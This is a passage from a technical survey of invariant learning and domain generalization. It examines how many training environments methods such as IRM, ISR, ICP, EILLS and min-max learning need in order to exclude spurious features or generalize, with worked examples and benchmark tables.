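Matching helped most when the layers became narrower, as the projections do in the theory. Using a separate group of environments for each layer, as the proof requires, saved computation but was no more accurate than using all environments in every layer. The experimenters chose the penalty weights by test accuracy, so the absolute numbers are optimistic.

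Real data are not linear mixtures of Gaussian features. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network first and applied ISR to the features in its last hidden layer. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for the label "contradiction". The numbers in the table are worst-group accuracies, averaged over ten runs. GroupDRO is a training method that minimizes the error in the worst group.

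| Dataset | Training | Original classifier | ISR with averages | ISR with covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 63% | 76% | 82% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| CelebA | ERM | 46% | 55% | 80% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88% | 91% | 90% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66% | 73% | 74% |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78% | 79% | 79% |

The gains over ERM are large, and on Waterbirds the version with averages still reached 73% when only a tenth of the training examples had environment labels. But the environments in these datasets are the values of the shortcut itself. In Waterbirds, one environment contains all the pictures with water backgrounds and the other all those with land backgrounds. These labels directly identify the feature to ignore, unlike a hospital's name or a camera's number. Two environments may therefore be enough here for a reason that has little to do with the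 theorem.

The ranking of the two versions also depends on the network. On Waterbirds features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, the version with averages raised worst-group accuracy from 53% to 72%, while the version with covariances reached only 56%. On ten-class Colored MNIST, the multiclass version raised ERM's average accuracy from 58% to 79% and IRM's from 74% to 82%. The best achievable accuracy is 99%, so much of the shortcut, or of the damage it did to the learned features, remained.

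### When the invariant features themselves shift

Suppose one hospital treats older patients than another, but the risk of a disease at a given age is the same in both. Age is then an invariant feature by IRM's definition. But patients with the disease are also older in the first hospital, so the distribution of age given the label differs, and a matching method would discard age as spurious. The classifier might be stable across hospitals, but it would lack one of the best predictors. Environments often differ in who or what gets sampled, so the assumption that invariant features have the same distribution given the label is hard to defend for most real data.

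Measurement noise can have the same effect. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label (2024)* models environments where the learner observes the invariant features with added noise, whose mean and variance differ between environments. A dirty camera lens could add such noise. The underlying relation between shape and label stays the same, but the distribution of observed shapes changes. The paper argues that this noise also causes problems for gradient-based invariance penalties, because the lowest achievable error then differs between environments.

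More environments make this worse. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that each added environment can only shrink the set of features that are invariant across all of them, so a strict method may discard information that is useful in most environments. The theorems assume that the invariant features match exactly, so in them extra environments remove only spurious features.

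IRM's own guarantee for linear regression avoids the problem. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives a version that allows the distribution of the invariant features to change arbitrarily between environments but requires more than 2d environments for d inputs.

### Labels that depend only on the invariant features

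Ahuja and colleagues also show that this guarantee does not carry over to classification. In the Gaussian model, the background contains information about the label that the shape doesn't. But when people label photographs, they usually look only at the animal, so the background adds nothing once the shape is known. Ahuja and colleagues call such invariant features *fully informative*. When the invariant features are fully informative, the training environments can be insufficient no matter how many there are.

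Their example has a binary invariant feature that always equals the label, and a binary spurious feature that agrees with it more than half the time, at a rate that depends on the environment. Consider the classifier that predicts 1 if

x_inv + 0.5·x_spu ≥ 0.75

This classifier makes no mistakes on the four possible inputs, so it has zero error in every training environment and satisfies the IRM constraint for classification error, even with infinitely many environments. But if the spurious feature takes the value 2 in a new environment, the classifier predicts 1 whatever the invariant feature is. Regression is less prone to this problem because squared error penalizes any deviation from the right weights, while classification error is the same for every boundary that separates the classes.

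The proposed remedy is an *information bottleneck*, a constraint that favours the features that carry the least information among those that predict equally well. In the example, x_inv alone takes two values and carries one bit. The sum x_inv + 0.5·x_spu takes four values and, if the two features agree 90% of the time, carries about 1.47 bits. The bottleneck therefore selects x_inv. In practice, the method penalizes the variance of the learned features.

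Ahuja and colleagues prove that the bottleneck and the invariance constraint together work for both fully and partially informative features. For classification, the guarantee also requires the invariant features in new environments to stay within the range of values that the training environments covered. Without this condition, no algorithm can have a guarantee for linear classification. If the training animals leave a gap between the shapes of cows and camels, many boundaries fit equally well, and the data do not determine how to classify an animal that falls into the gap. The number of training environments does not measure how well they cover the invariant features.

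A follow-up, *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022), penalizes the information that remains in the features once the label is known. It assumes that invariant features vary less within a class than spurious ones. On a ten-class Colored MNIST with two training environments, where the digits fully determine the label, ERM had 60% accuracy, IRM 62%, the bottleneck methods of Ahuja and colleagues 72%, and the new method 86%. On the original two-class version, where the labels are noisy and colour predicts them better than shape does, all five methods scored between 16% and 19%, far below chance. The assumption plausibly fails there, since colour varies less within a class than shape does.

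The same paper directly tests whether a bottleneck can replace missing environments, using the simulated task with equal variances, which in its standard form has five spurious dimensions. With three environments, every method scored 51% or 52%, about the level of guessing. With six, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, IRM reached 86% and the new method 84%, although the results varied widely between runs. On this task, the number of environments mattered more than the choice of penalty.

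### Attempts to relax the assumptions

Recent theory has relaxed some earlier requirements, but it has not shown that a few environments are enough under weaker assumptions. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) extends a result of Ahuja and colleagues beyond linear models, but requires "sufficient and diverse training domains", a condition it calls impractical. It also proves that transformations of the data can replace environments. If a model is optimal on the training data and stays optimal under every transformation that leaves the invariant features unchanged, such as replacing the background of a photograph, it generalizes as well as if it had been trained on those environments. However, applying all these transformations requires already knowing which features are invariant.

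Zhou and colleagues define invariance without the matching assumption, but their Gaussian analysis still assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment.

The following table lists the counts for unlimited data. All the entries assume linear mixtures of the features.

| Method | Main assumptions | Training environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, Gaussian classification | Invariant features fixed given the label; spurious means in general position | d_s + 1, or d_s + 2 if the variances differ |
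| ISR with averages | Same, but no condition on the variances | d_s + 1 |
| ISR with covariances | Invariant covariance fixed given the label; spurious variance differs between environments | 2 |
| ISR for k classes | Spurious means vary separately for each class | d_s/k + 1, with d_s/k rounded up |
| ISR for regression | Average of the invariant features fixed | d_s + 1 |
| Iterative feature matching | Invariant covariance fixed given the label; spurious covariances partly random | Proportional to log d_s, up to further logarithmic factors |
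| ERM and IRM in the same model | Same, with linearly independent spurious means | Can fail with d_s or fewer |
| IRM, linear regression | Invariant features may shift freely; environments in general position | More than 2d for d inputs |
| IRM with information bottleneck, classification with fully informative features | New environments stay within the range of invariant features seen in training | Depends on coverage, not on a count alone |

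## When can two environments reveal the causes of an outcome?

Two environments can reveal the causes of an outcome, however many candidates there are, if the learner observes each candidate separately and the second environment disturbs all of them. For example, a biologist who measures the activity of 20 genes observes each candidate separately, so she doesn't have to recover features from mixtures and only has to find out which genes influence the outcome.

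### Testing every subset

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method that *Causal inference using invariant prediction* introduced, relies on the fact that an outcome Y depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. For linear relations it has two steps:

1. For every subset of the candidates, including the empty one, regress Y on the subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all environments.
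2. Return the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

The set of direct causes fails the test only by chance. If it passes, every variable in the intersection of the passing subsets is a direct cause. With tests at the 5% level, the output therefore has at least a 95% probability of containing no false causes, regardless of how many environments there are or how little they differ. If the environments are too few or too similar, ICP returns fewer variables. With one environment, the empty subset passes, so ICP returns nothing.

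The number of environments needed to find *all* the causes depends on how the environments arise. For linear Gaussian models without hidden common causes, the paper's identifiability theorem starts from one undisturbed environment and gives three sufficient conditions:

- For each candidate, there is an environment that holds only this variable fixed, at a value other than its usual mean. With d candidates, this takes d + 1 environments.
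- For each candidate, there is an environment that changes only this variable's noise. This also takes d + 1.
- A single further environment changes the noise of all the candidates at once, by independent random amounts. This takes two environments for any d.

With 20 genes, each of the first two conditions requires 21 environments, while the third requires two. The third condition is realistic for some experiments, such as gene knock-outs with side effects on many other genes.

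In a three-variable example, the outcome is Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the causes X₁ and X₂ are independent. X₁, X₂ and the noise each have variance 1 in the first environment. Regressing Y on any subset of the causes gives coefficients of 1 in every environment, so only a difference in error variance between environments can reveal that a subset is not invariant.

| Environment | Error variance, no inputs | X₁ | X₂ | X₁ and X₂ |
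|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Variance of X₁ raised to 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Variance of X₂ raised to 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Both variances raised to 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The first two environments exclude every subset except {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so ICP returns only X₁. Adding the third environment excludes {X₁}, and ICP then returns both causes. The first and fourth environments are also enough to identify both causes, because together they exclude every subset except {X₁, X₂}.

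ICP can miss the causes if an intervention fixes a variable at its mean. Suppose X₂ is −X₁ plus noise, Y is again X₁ + X₂ + noise, and X₁ has the same distribution as the noise in X₂. If one environment holds X₁ at zero and another holds X₂ at zero, Y has the same distribution in all three environments. The empty subset therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP returns no causes even though each candidate had its own intervention.

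One intervention on a single variable can also be enough. A second theorem in the same paper applies when all the other causes of Y directly influence one cause, which influences none of them. Intervening on only this "youngest" cause reveals the whole set of causes, except for coefficient values that have probability zero. Intervening on an effect of Y only rules out that variable as a cause.

### Choosing the best invariant subset

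ICP has to exclude every subset that lacks a cause, since one such subset is enough to remove that cause from the intersection. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, avoid this by looking for the invariant subset that predicts best. Their method, EILLS, minimizes over the weights β

Σₑ Rᵉ(β) + γ · Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} · Σₑ (average of (Y − β·X)·Xⱼ in environment e)²

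The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes any correlation, in any environment, between the rule's errors and a variable the rule uses. Such a correlation means that a different weight would be better in that environment. The indicator 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} removes the penalty for variables with a weight of zero. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when β is the best linear rule for the variables it uses in every environment.

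In the regression example at the start, where σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the errors of the rule "predict X₁" have covariances of 10 and 20 with X₂, respectively. The rule doesn't use X₂, so its penalty is zero. If the weight on X₂ were 0.001, the penalty would be about (10² + 20²)γ = 500γ. This is why EILLS can remove a spurious variable completely, while a smooth penalty may only shrink its weight.

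That example also shows how the two methods define invariance differently. The noise in Y changes between the environments, so ICP rejects every subset, including {X₁}. EILLS requires only the average of Y, given its causes, to stay the same, so it accepts {X₁}.

The methods also fail in different ways. In one example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with all coefficients and noise variances equal to 1. The second environment raises some of the noise variances to 4.

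| Variables disturbed | Subsets that pass ICP's test | ICP returns | EILLS selects (large γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ | X₁ and X₂ |
| X₂ | empty set, {X₁} | nothing | X₁ |
| X₁ and X₂ | {X₁} | X₁ | X₁ |

If only X₁ changes, the regression on both variables has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 in each environment, and EILLS selects it because its error is half that of the regression on X₁ alone. ICP leaves out causes when the environments are uninformative, while EILLS includes effects of Y. An environment that disturbs every covariate solves both problems.

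### A condition without a count

With unlimited data and a large enough γ, the main condition for EILLS to find the true coefficients is that every subset of variables containing a spurious one has different regression coefficients in at least two environments. A variable is spurious if it correlates with the noise in Y, averaged over the environments.

This condition restricts how the environments differ but not how many there are. Two environments can satisfy it regardless of the number of variables, but identical environments cannot, even if there are 100 of them. Fan and colleagues call it near-minimal because every method that uses only linear information needs it. If the data are Gaussian and a subset of variables that includes a spurious one has the same regression coefficients in every environment, the average of Y given that subset is as stable as the average of Y given the causes.

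The condition can fail by coincidence even when the environments are very different. In an example from the paper, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 0.5, and X₂ is s·Y plus noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives a coefficient of s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 for both s = 0.5 and s = 2, so X₂ looks invariant across these two environments. Its error is 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. The average is 0.5, the same as the error of X₁, so the EILLS objective cannot distinguish the two rules. Adding a third environment with s = 1 would distinguish them, since the coefficient there is 0.5. But this coincidence requires the two values of s to multiply to exactly 1, so almost any other pair would have avoided it.

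Near-coincidences are a problem with finite data. In the same example, away from that special case, the required γ grows roughly as the square of (s₁ + s₂)/(s₁ − s₂), so if the difference between s₁ and s₂ is one tenth as large, γ must be about 100 times as large. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with cows that usually appear on grass and camels that usually appear on sand. If they do so 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other, a moderate γ is enough, but 90% and 89% require a much larger γ and more data.

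"Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares" simulates 12 candidate variables, three of them causes, in two environments that differ in how two of the other variables are generated. With 200 samples per environment, the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients was about 0.1 for the paper's method, EILLS. For pooled least squares, it stayed near 4 at every sample size. ICP still missed causes with 1,000 samples per environment, and IRM moved only slightly away from the pooled solution even with the best possible penalty weight.

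### The Bayesian version

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) models the differences between environments. Each candidate variable has one of two roles, cause of Y or spurious variable. A cause has a single coefficient in the equation for Y, shared by all environments. A spurious variable has its own equation, in which it depends on Y through a coefficient α that may differ between environments. The method computes the probability of each role given the data.

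In their linear Gaussian model, where the causes are independent of each other, the data identify the true set of causes if every wrong set meets the condition for its type:

- If the wrong set only omits causes, their combined contribution to the mean or variance of Y must differ between some two environments.
- If it only adds spurious variables, the sum of α² divided by noise variance, taken over the added variables, must differ between some two environments.
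- If it does both, the spurious variables must not make up exactly for the missing causes in every environment.

Each condition needs only one pair of environments that differ, so two environments can satisfy all of them. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An environment that reverses the sign of every α doesn't satisfy the second condition, because α² is unchanged. In a simulation, however, adding such an environment improved recovery far more than adding a duplicate of the first environment, even when the duplicate came with more data in total. With a single true cause and only the duplicate added, recovery remained poor at every sample size.

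A harder simulation had 14 candidates: two causes, eight spurious variables and four irrelevant ones. With 50 samples per environment, each method found exactly the right set in the following share of 100 runs. The earlier Bayesian method comes from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*.

| Environments | Bayesian version of 2026 | Earlier Bayesian method | EILLS |
|---|---|---|---|
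| 2 | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 90% | 17% | 6% |
| 6 | 95% | 40% | 7% |

Two environments are therefore far from enough at this sample size, even if identifiability theorems show that two can suffice with unlimited data. The comparison favours the new method because the data came from the kind of model it assumes. Each added environment also introduced a new direction of change.

Finding the causes was even harder in real data. Zhang and colleagues used measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells under 14 experimental conditions, and compared the selected variables with a network that biologists consider established. ICP selected no variables at any of four significance levels. For the eight targets where at least one method found an invariant set, 20% to 82% of the new method's selections were causes according to the network, and it found 39% to 81% of the known causes.

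### The price of searching

ICP tests all 2^d subsets of d candidate causes, about a million for d = 20 and 10¹² for d = 40. Assuming at most three causes cuts the million to 1,351, and a preliminary regression can shorten the list of candidates further, provided that it doesn't drop a cause. EILLS is also hard to compute. Its indicator makes the objective jump whenever a weight becomes zero, and its guarantees hold only for the global minimum, which Fan and colleagues find by exhaustive search. Smooth approximations allow gradient descent, but it isn't guaranteed to reach this minimum. The earlier Bayesian method also replaces its exact search with an approximation, which can handle 6,169 genes at once.

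Gu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with only two environments, so no algorithm can avoid this amount of computation in general unless P = NP. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer with relative error below d^(−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, however much data it has. Sparse regression is easier in this respect, because efficient methods such as the lasso give reasonable predictions even where they select the wrong variables. Making the inputs uncorrelated in all environments but one doesn't help. In the worst case, searching all small subsets gives no information about whether a larger one is invariant.

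Their own method therefore limits the search to subsets of at most k variables. For each variable, it finds the subset containing that variable whose regression changes least between environments. The size of this change sets the penalty on the variable's weight in an otherwise ordinary least-squares problem, which is convex and easy to solve. The method recovers the causes if each belongs to some invariant subset of at most k variables.

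Gu and colleagues tried it with k = 2 on the daily returns of two property companies. They used 199 other returns as candidates and two periods of 100 days as training environments. This requires checking 19,900 subsets instead of about 10⁶⁰. In the worst of four later periods, the method explained 13% of the variation for one company and 5% for the other. For both companies, three of the four competing methods did worse than predicting zero, and the fourth did so for one company. The gains are small, but the method used only two environments and little computing time.

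### Why the result does not carry over to scrambled inputs

Two environments are sufficient here because the learner chooses from a short list of subsets of the inputs. It cannot adjust a subset to make its regression coefficients agree between the environments, so one well-chosen environment can make the coefficients of every wrong subset disagree. A learner that can form any weighted sum of its inputs has a continuum of candidates, so the linear count of more than d_s environments applies to it.

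In the earlier example with spurious means (1, 0) and (0, 1), two environments are enough if z_c, z₁ and z₂ are on the list. The best coefficients of z₁ and z₂ are 2 and 0 in the first environment and 0 and 2 in the second, so every subset with a spurious feature fails. IRM still accepts the sum z₁ + z₂, because its featurizer can fix the two weights in advance, and only their common multiplier has to be the same in both environments.

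Suppose the list contains the mixtures x₁ = z_c + z₁, x₂ = z_c + z₂ and x₃ = z₁ + z₂, with all feature variances equal to 1. Of the seven non-empty subsets, only {x₃} passes. A search for the best invariant subset therefore returns z₁ + z₂, the purely spurious feature that was 8% accurate when both means were reversed. The invariant feature is half of x₁ + x₂ − x₃, but the subset {x₁, x₂, x₃} fails because its regression also uses the spurious features. ICP would return no features, because the empty subset also passes. Covariance methods can undo this mixing with two environments, but only if the spurious variances or covariances differ between them.

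Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, draw the same distinction for nonlinear relations. In their method, one neural network predicts Y from a chosen subset of the variables, while a separate network for each environment uses the same subset to search for patterns in the errors. Two environments can be enough because the method can only keep or drop each listed variable. The relation between the variables and Y can be as complicated as a neural network can represent, but the variables must be on the list.

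## How many environments are enough if future ones come from the same source?

A few hundred training environments or fewer can be enough if future environments come from the same source, whatever the number of spurious dimensions, provided the learner accepts failure in a small share of environments and chooses from a limited set of classifiers. Linear methods need more than d_s environments because their predictor has to stay reliable in every environment the model allows, including one that reverses all spurious correlations. A hospital group that expects its next hospitals to resemble its present ones may accept a diagnostic system that works in 95% of them.

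### Most environments instead of all

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study this weaker demand. They assume a family of possible environments and a probability distribution over it. The learner gets data from E environments drawn independently at random and picks a classifier from a fixed model class. Four numbers define success:

- τ is the tolerated error, for example 30%.
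- φ is the failure rate, the share of environments in which the classifier may exceed τ.
- δ is the accepted risk of drawing training environments so unrepresentative that the result does not hold.
- α is a margin. Some classifier in the model class must have an error of at most τ − α in every environment.

The *domain sample complexity* is the smallest E for which some learner succeeds whatever the distribution over the family. The theory assumes that one good classifier exists, but nothing else about how the environments relate to each other. That classifier doesn't have to be the best one in any environment, and it may use spurious features.

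Earlier work on random environments aimed for a low *average* error. *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) proved that the gap between training error and average error over the population shrinks in proportion to 1/√E, given enough data from each environment. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) credits the idea of drawing environments at random to papers by Baxter from 1997 and 2000.

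The 2011 application was sorting blood cells, with each patient as an environment. The method trained on ten patients, then adapted its classifier to the unlabelled cells of each of 25 new patients. It misclassified 2.29% of the test cells, compared with 2.32% for a single classifier trained on the pooled data, so the adaptation gained very little.

A predictor with a low average error across environments can still fail completely in some of them. An average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of environments and 100% error in the rest. Even with an average of 5%, the error could exceed 30% in nearly one environment in six.

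### Choosing from a short list

A guarantee for most environments can require few training environments. If a single classifier exceeds the tolerated error in more than 5% of environments, the chance that it stays within the limit in all E random environments is less than 0.95^E, which falls below 5% at E = 59.

If the learner chooses from N classifiers and keeps one that passed in every training environment, the chance that any bad classifier passed in all of them is at most N × 0.95^E. Keeping this below 5% takes 86 environments for four classifiers, 194 for a thousand and 328 for a million. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of N, and d_s does not appear in the bound. The bound assumes enough data from each environment to measure the errors accurately.

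This calculation does not cover linear classifiers or neural networks, because there are infinitely many of each. But two classifiers that pass and fail in the same environments count as one for this purpose, so the number of environments needed depends on how many different patterns of passing and failing the model class can produce.

### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao measure this variety with the *domain shattering dimension*, written G here. A set of environments is *shattered* if, for every way of dividing it into two groups (either of which may be empty), the model class contains a classifier whose error is

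below τ − α in every environment of the first group, and above τ in every environment of the second.

G is the size of the largest set in the family that the model class shatters. It also depends on τ and α.

Suppose τ is 30% and α is 10%, so a classifier passes with an error below 20% and fails with one above 30%. The model class consists of four classifiers, and the family of three wildlife cameras:

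| Classifier relies on | Error at camera A | Error at camera B | Error at camera C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Vegetation | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Light | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Time of day | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Cameras A and B are shattered, because the four classifiers produce all four combinations: pass at both, pass only at A, pass only at B, and fail at both. Cameras B and C are not shattered, because every classifier that passes at one also passes at the other. Shattering all three cameras would take eight classifiers, and there are only four, so G is 2. Adding a thousand cameras that behave like B would not change G. If the tolerated error rose to 45%, no classifier would fail at any camera, and G would be zero.

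The last case is why the definition uses one fixed threshold. The older *fat-shattering dimension* allows a different threshold for each environment, so it can be large even when every classifier is good enough everywhere.

### Upper and lower bounds

The upper bound comes from a min-max rule, which chooses the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training environment. Training on pooled data (ERM) can fail here. In an example from the paper, one classifier has an error of 30% in every environment, while another has no errors in half the environments and 50% in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%, while the min-max rule picks the first.

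If the estimated errors are accurate to within ε and some classifier has an error of at most τ − α − 2ε everywhere, the chosen classifier has an error below τ − α in every training environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, its failure rate in the population is then at most

φ = C · (G·log²E + log(1/δ))/E

where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The proof uses a hypothetical second random draw of E environments. A classifier with a failure rate above φ would probably fail in more than φE/2 of them. If one shuffles both draws together and splits them again at random, the chance that all these failures land in the second half is at most (1 − φ/4)^E. This has to hold for every pattern of passes and failures the model class can produce. G limits the number of patterns to roughly E^(G·log E), and that exponent produces the log² in the bound.

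For the lower bound, Dwork, Hu and Shao pair each of G shattered environments with another, so that no classifier does well in both. A coin flip decides which member of each pair is in the population. The G chosen environments together make up a share 4φ of the population, and the rest is an environment in which every classifier is always right. A learner that has not seen the chosen member of a pair can only guess which one it is. For φ below 1/8 and δ below 1/4, every learner therefore needs a number of training environments E that is at least G/(16φ) and large enough that (1 − 4φ)^E is at most 2δ.

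Unlike the upper bound, the lower bound requires the family to include the twins, and it applies to a stricter error limit (just under 22.2% when τ is 30% and α is 10%). Without the twins, the number of environments needed can be zero. For example, if the inputs from different environments never overlap, a learner that knows the family can work out the right classifier in advance.

With δ = 5%, the bounds give these numbers. The last column sets C to 1 and uses natural logarithms, so it is an illustration and not a guarantee.

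| G | Failure rate φ | Environments needed at least | Enough if C were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 11 | about 2,500 |
| 10 | 5% | 13 | about 19,600 |
| 10 | 1% | 63 | about 140,900 |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the log² factor. For the four classifiers in the camera example, where G is 2, the direct calculation gave 86 environments, so the general formula can be very pessimistic. Apart from the logarithms, both bounds are roughly proportional to G/φ.

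The min-max rule also needs accurate error estimates in every training environment, so the total amount of labelled data grows with E. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) avoids this growth by letting the chosen classifier fail in a fixed share of the training environments. If that share is 5%, the learner can take its data from randomly chosen environments, so the total no longer grows with E, but the classifier's failure rate in the population may be 5% higher. The number of environments still has to grow with G.

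### Where the number of spurious dimensions went

G is hard to calculate, but the *VC dimension* V of the model class gives an upper limit. V is the largest number of inputs that the class's classifiers can label in every possible way. Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that G is at most of order V·log(1/α) for any family of environments. Any model class that can be learned from a finite sample in one environment can therefore also be learned from a finite number of environments.

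The logarithm is necessary. V is 1 for classifiers that output "yes" whenever a single number exceeds a cut-off. The paper constructs environments in which moving the cut-off makes the error alternate between slightly below and slightly above 30%, in a different pattern for each environment. These classifiers shatter four such environments with a margin of 1% and seven with a margin of 0.1%.

The general limit on G grows with every added feature, including spurious ones, because linear classifiers with n inputs have a VC dimension V of n + 1. In the Gaussian model, G itself can grow too. Suppose there are d_s environments, each with a different spurious feature that predicts the label there and nowhere else. If the predictive feature has mean √d_s and all variances are 1, a classifier that gives every spurious feature a weight of +1 or −1 has an error of 16% in environments where that feature's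 weight has the right sign and 84% where it has the wrong one. The signs can be chosen to produce any pattern of low and high error, so these classifiers shatter all d_s environments, and G is at least d_s.

Similar environments have the opposite effect. If the family falls into a few groups, and within each group no classifier's error differs by more than α/2 from its error in a central environment, G is at most the number of groups. If no classifier's error differs by more than α between any two environments in the family, a single training environment is enough, because a classifier that is accurate in one environment is also accurate in the others. IRM cannot exclude any spurious features with one environment, but the aim here is only low error.

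Nonlinear models that treat each region of the input space separately are at the other extreme. The predictor of Rosenfeld and colleagues ignores spurious features inside balls around the training environments and uses them elsewhere. If a model class contains such predictors for any number of balls, then for any chosen subset of well-separated environments, some predictor in the class succeeds in that subset and fails in the rest. G is then unlimited, so the upper bound gives no guarantee.

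### Predicting a set of labels

When no single label is reliable in most environments, a predictor can output several. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) counts such a predictor as successful in an environment if, for every label, the output includes that label in at least 90% of the cases where it is correct. The predictor should succeed in as many environments as possible while keeping the sets small, since a set of all labels is always right but useless.

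Estimating every predictor's failure rate to within φ takes on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/φ² environments, where D is again a dimension that counts patterns of success and failure. With D = 10 and φ = δ = 5%, this is about 5,200 times an unknown constant. φ is squared because the estimate also has to be accurate for predictors that fail in some training environments.

For linear predictors with two or more inputs, D is infinite unless one restricts the environments. Dwork, Hu and Shao avoid this by using a margin, α. Here there is no margin (α = 0), because an environment with 89.9% recall counts as a failure and one with 90% as a success, so V·log(1/α) is infinite too. Tsibulsky and colleagues get a finite count for Gaussian data whose covariance has the same shape in every environment. That count grows linearly with the number of inputs, including spurious ones.

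They also tested two methods on real data. SET-COVER trains a network to keep its label sets small while meeting the target in every training environment. Robust conformal prediction starts from an ordinary classifier and adds a label to the set if its score meets the threshold for at least one training environment. In each cell, the first number is the share of unseen environments that reached the target, and the second is the typical number of labels in a set.

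| Dataset | Environments | Possible labels | ERM | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (tumour scans) | Patients | 2 | 63%; 1.0 | 93%; 1.79 | 71%; 1.05 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Regions and years | 3 | 8%; 1.0 | 43%; 1.17 | 72%; 1.10 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | Locations | 3 | 71%; 1.0 | 86%; 2.00 | 82%; 1.01 |

The 93% on Camelyon looks better than it is, because a typical set size of 1.79 means that the method usually returned both labels, "tumour" and "no tumour". SET-COVER's gains came with much smaller increases in set size, but it still missed the target in 18% to 29% of unseen environments. Its results also varied between runs, by up to 22 points either way on FMoW.

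### What a classifier can get wrong and still pass

A low failure rate does not show that a classifier ignores spurious features. Suppose a classifier that uses only the landscape tells cows from camels correctly in 80% to 95% of pictures, depending on the country, while one that uses only shape is right in 78% everywhere. The landscape classifier's error is at most 20%, so it meets a limit of 30% in every country in the population, and the min-max rule selects it over the shape classifier. An invariance test could reject it after two countries, because its accuracy varies between countries. The guarantee for most environments provides no grounds for rejecting it, however many countries the learner sees. The landscape classifier will still fail on pictures of cows on beaches if no country in the population has them.

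Random sampling can also miss rare environments. If one environment in 10,000 reverses the correlation, 100 random draws have a 1% chance of including it. A classifier that is always wrong in that environment can still have a failure rate of only 0.01%. Guaranteeing a rate that low would take at least 6,250 environments when G is 10.

The weaker demand has the practical advantage of being testable. If a classifier passes in all of 59 fresh, randomly drawn environments, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%, without any theory about its features. For success in *every* environment, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* concludes that the known sufficient conditions are impossible to verify from a limited number of training environments. Being optimal in all the training environments is necessary but not sufficient.

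Random sampling is the assumption most likely to fail. Dwork, Hu and Shao were motivated by the problem of bringing diagnostic tools from leading research hospitals to remote communities that had no part in the research. But remote clinics are not a random draw from the same source as research hospitals, so a guarantee for 95% of research hospitals does not extend to remote clinics.

*Rural Readiness* therefore drops the assumption and lets an adversary choose both the training environments and the new one. No fixed error limit is possible, since the training environments may all be identical and the new one entirely different. The paper instead gives a relative guarantee that, in any new environment, the learned classifier does at most slightly worse than the worst classifier in the model class that passed in every training environment. This guarantee is strong if the training hospitals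 ruled out every classifier that fails in remote clinics. But if a classifier that relies on one manufacturer's scanner also passed, then in a clinic with a different scanner the guarantee allows an error as high as that classifier's.

In the worst case, a few labelled examples from the clinic would not reduce the amount of training data needed. They help only once there are roughly enough to train a classifier on the clinic's data alone.

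## What is guaranteed against shifts that training showed only partly?

If environments differ only by shifts in the variables of a linear system, two environments are enough to bound a predictor's error under further shifts in the same direction, up to a strength the user chooses in advance. The data alone give no bound for shifts in directions absent from training.

These results assume that future environments differ from the training ones in the same ways that the training ones differ from each other, only more strongly. The future environments don't have to come from the same source. For example, a remote clinic may be further from every research hospital used in training than those hospitals are from each other.

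### Penalizing the average error of each environment

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) starts from an *anchor variable*, an observed variable that may influence all the others but is not influenced by them. It can be continuous, but if it is a category, such as hospital or experimental batch, each of its values is an environment. The learner needs it only during training.

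For a linear rule b·X, let the error be Y − b·X, and let wₑ be the share of the data that comes from environment e. Anchor regression then solves

minimize over b: Σₑ wₑ · (variance of the error in e) + γ · Σₑ wₑ · (average error in e)²

The ordinary squared error is the sum of these two parts, so γ = 1 gives ordinary least-squares regression on the pooled data. Setting γ = 0 ignores the averages, which is equivalent to subtracting each environment's averages from the data before fitting. As γ goes to infinity, the rule has to bring the average error in every environment as close to zero as possible. That limit is *instrumental variables regression*, a standard method in economics for estimating causal effects. For any finite γ, the rule is easy to compute by multiplying each environment's averages by √γ and running an ordinary regression, which avoids the difficult optimization that IRM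 requires.

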